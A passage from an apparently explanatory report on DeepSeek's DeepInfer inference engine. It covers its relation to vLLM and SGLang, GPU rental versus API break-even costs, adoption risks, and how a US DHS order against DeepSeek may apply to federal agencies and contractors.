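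Developers of other engines can study DeepInfer as a working example of how DeepSeek's kernels fit together, and they can reuse its code under the Apache license. The Ascend code may be the most valuable part because the other engines are further behind in Ascend support.

vLLM and SGLang both use DeepSeek's techniques and kernels, but it is less clear what they have taken from DeepInfer itself. Much of that work came before DeepInfer's release on 20 October. SGLang had bounded replay in September, and one vLLM setup with DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel uses a development build from 12 October. The sources were probably DeepSeek's earlier libraries and its technical report. There is no confirmed case of either project copying part of DeepInfer's upper layer.

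### Should a firm rent 128 GPUs or use DeepSeek's API?

Consider a US firm that runs coding agents and is thinking of renting DeepSeek's recommended minimum, 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. 龙's range for a top GPU is $2 to $4 per hour. At $4, the monthly bill is:

128 GPUs × $4 × 730 hours = $373,760

This example assumes that 95% of the firm's tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output, so about 96% of input comes from the cache. American office hours fall outside DeepSeek's peak hours, so the firm would pay off-peak prices, which average 1.485 cents per million tokens for this mix. Renting then breaks even at about 25.2 trillion tokens a month. That is only about half a percent of the traffic on DeepSeek's own cluster, but it is a lot for one firm. At 142,000 input tokens per request, it is more than 170 million requests a month.

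At DeepInfer's published B200 speeds, this volume would use about 8% of the GPUs' capacity. At an average utilization of 50%, the GPUs could process about 150 trillion tokens a month, which would cost $2.2 million through the API.

The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change | Break-even tokens per month |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 trillion |
| Rent of $2 per GPU-hour | 12.6 trillion |
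| Rent of $8.30 per GPU-hour | 52 trillion |
| All traffic at DeepSeek's peak prices | 12.6 trillion |
| Four engineers at $20,000 a month each | 30.6 trillion |
| Short chats, with 1,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens | 1.25 trillion |

The $8.30 is based on CFi.CN's unreliable figure for renting a B200 machine in China and assumes the machine has eight GPUs. Rents well above $4 are still plausible where export controls restrict supply.

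These calculations assume that the firm's own cache works as well as DeepSeek's, but it wouldn't with the public code alone. If no cache survives between an agent's turns, the 64 prefill GPUs have to process every input token, and they can handle at most about 13.5 trillion a month. DeepSeek would charge about $200,000 for the same tokens, so the firm would lose money even if those GPUs were busy around the clock.

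A suitable cache store doesn't have to be enormous. At the break-even volume and 890 bytes per token, three days of new text would take up about 110 terabytes. Writing software that finds and loads the right entries in time is harder.

#### How does a smaller deployment change the answer?

vLLM can run V4.1-Flash on two B200s, which cuts the rent to 1/64 of the original:

| Deployment | Monthly rent at $4 | Break-even, agents | Break-even, short chats |
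|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer on 128 GPUs | $373,760 | 25.2 trillion tokens | 1.25 trillion |
| vLLM or SGLang on 4 GPUs | $11,680 | 787 billion | 39 billion |
| vLLM on 2 GPUs | $5,840 | 393 billion | 19 billion |

Each GPU has to do the same amount of work to pay for itself in every row, but this is harder in a small group. With two B200s, reading the expert weights adds about 18 milliseconds to a DeepInfer step of roughly 10 milliseconds. At 3.5 tokens per step, each user gets roughly 125 tokens per second. To break even on agents, the pair has to generate about 1,500 tokens per second, which takes about 12 requests in progress around the clock, or 36 if all the traffic comes in an eight-hour day.

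vLLM's guide has settings for two B200s at these loads. One of them sets aside 64 gibibytes of ordinary memory for caches, enough for about 240 conversations of 142,000 tokens if each token takes 2,000 bytes. A firm can therefore get much of the benefit of caching without building a storage cluster.

Small servers could also cost less than the 128-GPU system at the volume where that system breaks even. On paper, 12 servers with four GPUs each could process those 25 trillion tokens a month for about $140,000, with around 43 requests in progress on each server. That assumes evenly spread traffic, which never happens in practice, but even twice as many servers would cost less than the 128-GPU system's $374,000. The wide layout is worth its cost at much higher volumes, where every GPU has dozens of requests to work on.

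For this firm, DeepSeek's API is cheapest below roughly 400 billion tokens a month. Above that, a few vLLM or SGLang servers are the natural next step. If the firm keeps a second server in case the first fails, the threshold doubles. Some firms can't accept the API regardless of price, though, because it stores data on servers in China.

### What are the risks of adopting DeepInfer?

As of early December, DeepInfer has no confirmed deployments outside DeepSeek. SGLang's developers say their engine runs on more than 400,000 GPUs. An operator who hits a fault in SGLang can therefore often find someone who has already solved it, while a DeepInfer user may have to wait for DeepSeek's engineers.

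DeepSeek's engineers have other work. In 2025 the company lacked the staff to maintain a large public project, and it hasn't explained how it will find them now. Its own service depends on DeepInfer, so it has a reason to keep the software fast. But it has less reason to fix a problem that appears only on another company's network, or to write an H200 version.

How actively an engine is developed can matter more than how fast it is when you choose it. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* compares SGLang's April 2026 results on V4-Pro with those from June. Throughput rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU, at roughly 50 tokens per second per user in both tests. Part of the increase came from speculative decoding, which the April test didn't use. An engine that is as fast as SGLang today could be well behind in two months if its developers pause work on it.

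Depending on DeepSeek's models is a commercial risk as well as a technical one. If another lab releases a better model, a company using DeepInfer may have to abandon some of the server and cache software it wrote. The company can limit the damage by having its apps use a common request format, such as Chat Completions, and by keeping a small vLLM server for trials. The vLLM server also provides a fallback if a DeepInfer update goes wrong.

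### Does the US order against DeepSeek cover open-source code?

US federal civilian agencies face a legal limit as well as these practical ones. On 19 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ordered these agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. Johnson dates the order to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives a release date of 24 July.

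Much of DHS's reasoning concerns data that reaches servers in China, which wouldn't happen if an agency ran DeepInfer on its own machines. But DHS also warns that the models may contain malware or other security flaws, and that risk would apply to downloaded weights too.

The wording that Bot Mutiny quotes leaves it unclear whether the order covers open-source code. The ban on purchases might not apply to free software, because an agency doesn't buy it. But the duty to remove DeepSeek products is broader, and DeepSeek made DeepInfer. An agency should assume that the order covers both DeepInfer and V4.1-Flash, whichever engine runs the model.

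vLLM and SGLang are harder cases. The order extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That could mean only apps built on DeepSeek's models, or it could include an engine that contains DeepSeek's kernels, even when the engine runs another company's model. The narrower reading seems more likely, given how widely people use these engines, but an agency would need an answer from the government's lawyers.

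Agencies can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception for a compelling reason, such as a critical task they couldn't otherwise perform. Bot Mutiny quotes a deadline of 60 days after the order was issued. Counted from 24 July, that deadline fell on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. The notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

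The DHS order doesn't bind the whole government. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that DHS can exclude suppliers for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of government. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that private use is also unaffected, though tracing DeepSeek's technology inside other companies' products will be difficult.

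The rules are less clear for companies that sell to the government. After an earlier order under the same law, against the software company Acronis AG, National Law Review noted that contractors could only guess what counted as prohibited "use". A contractor should find out where it already uses DeepSeek's models and code, including kernels inside other engines, and ask its contracting officer before adopting DeepInfer for government work.
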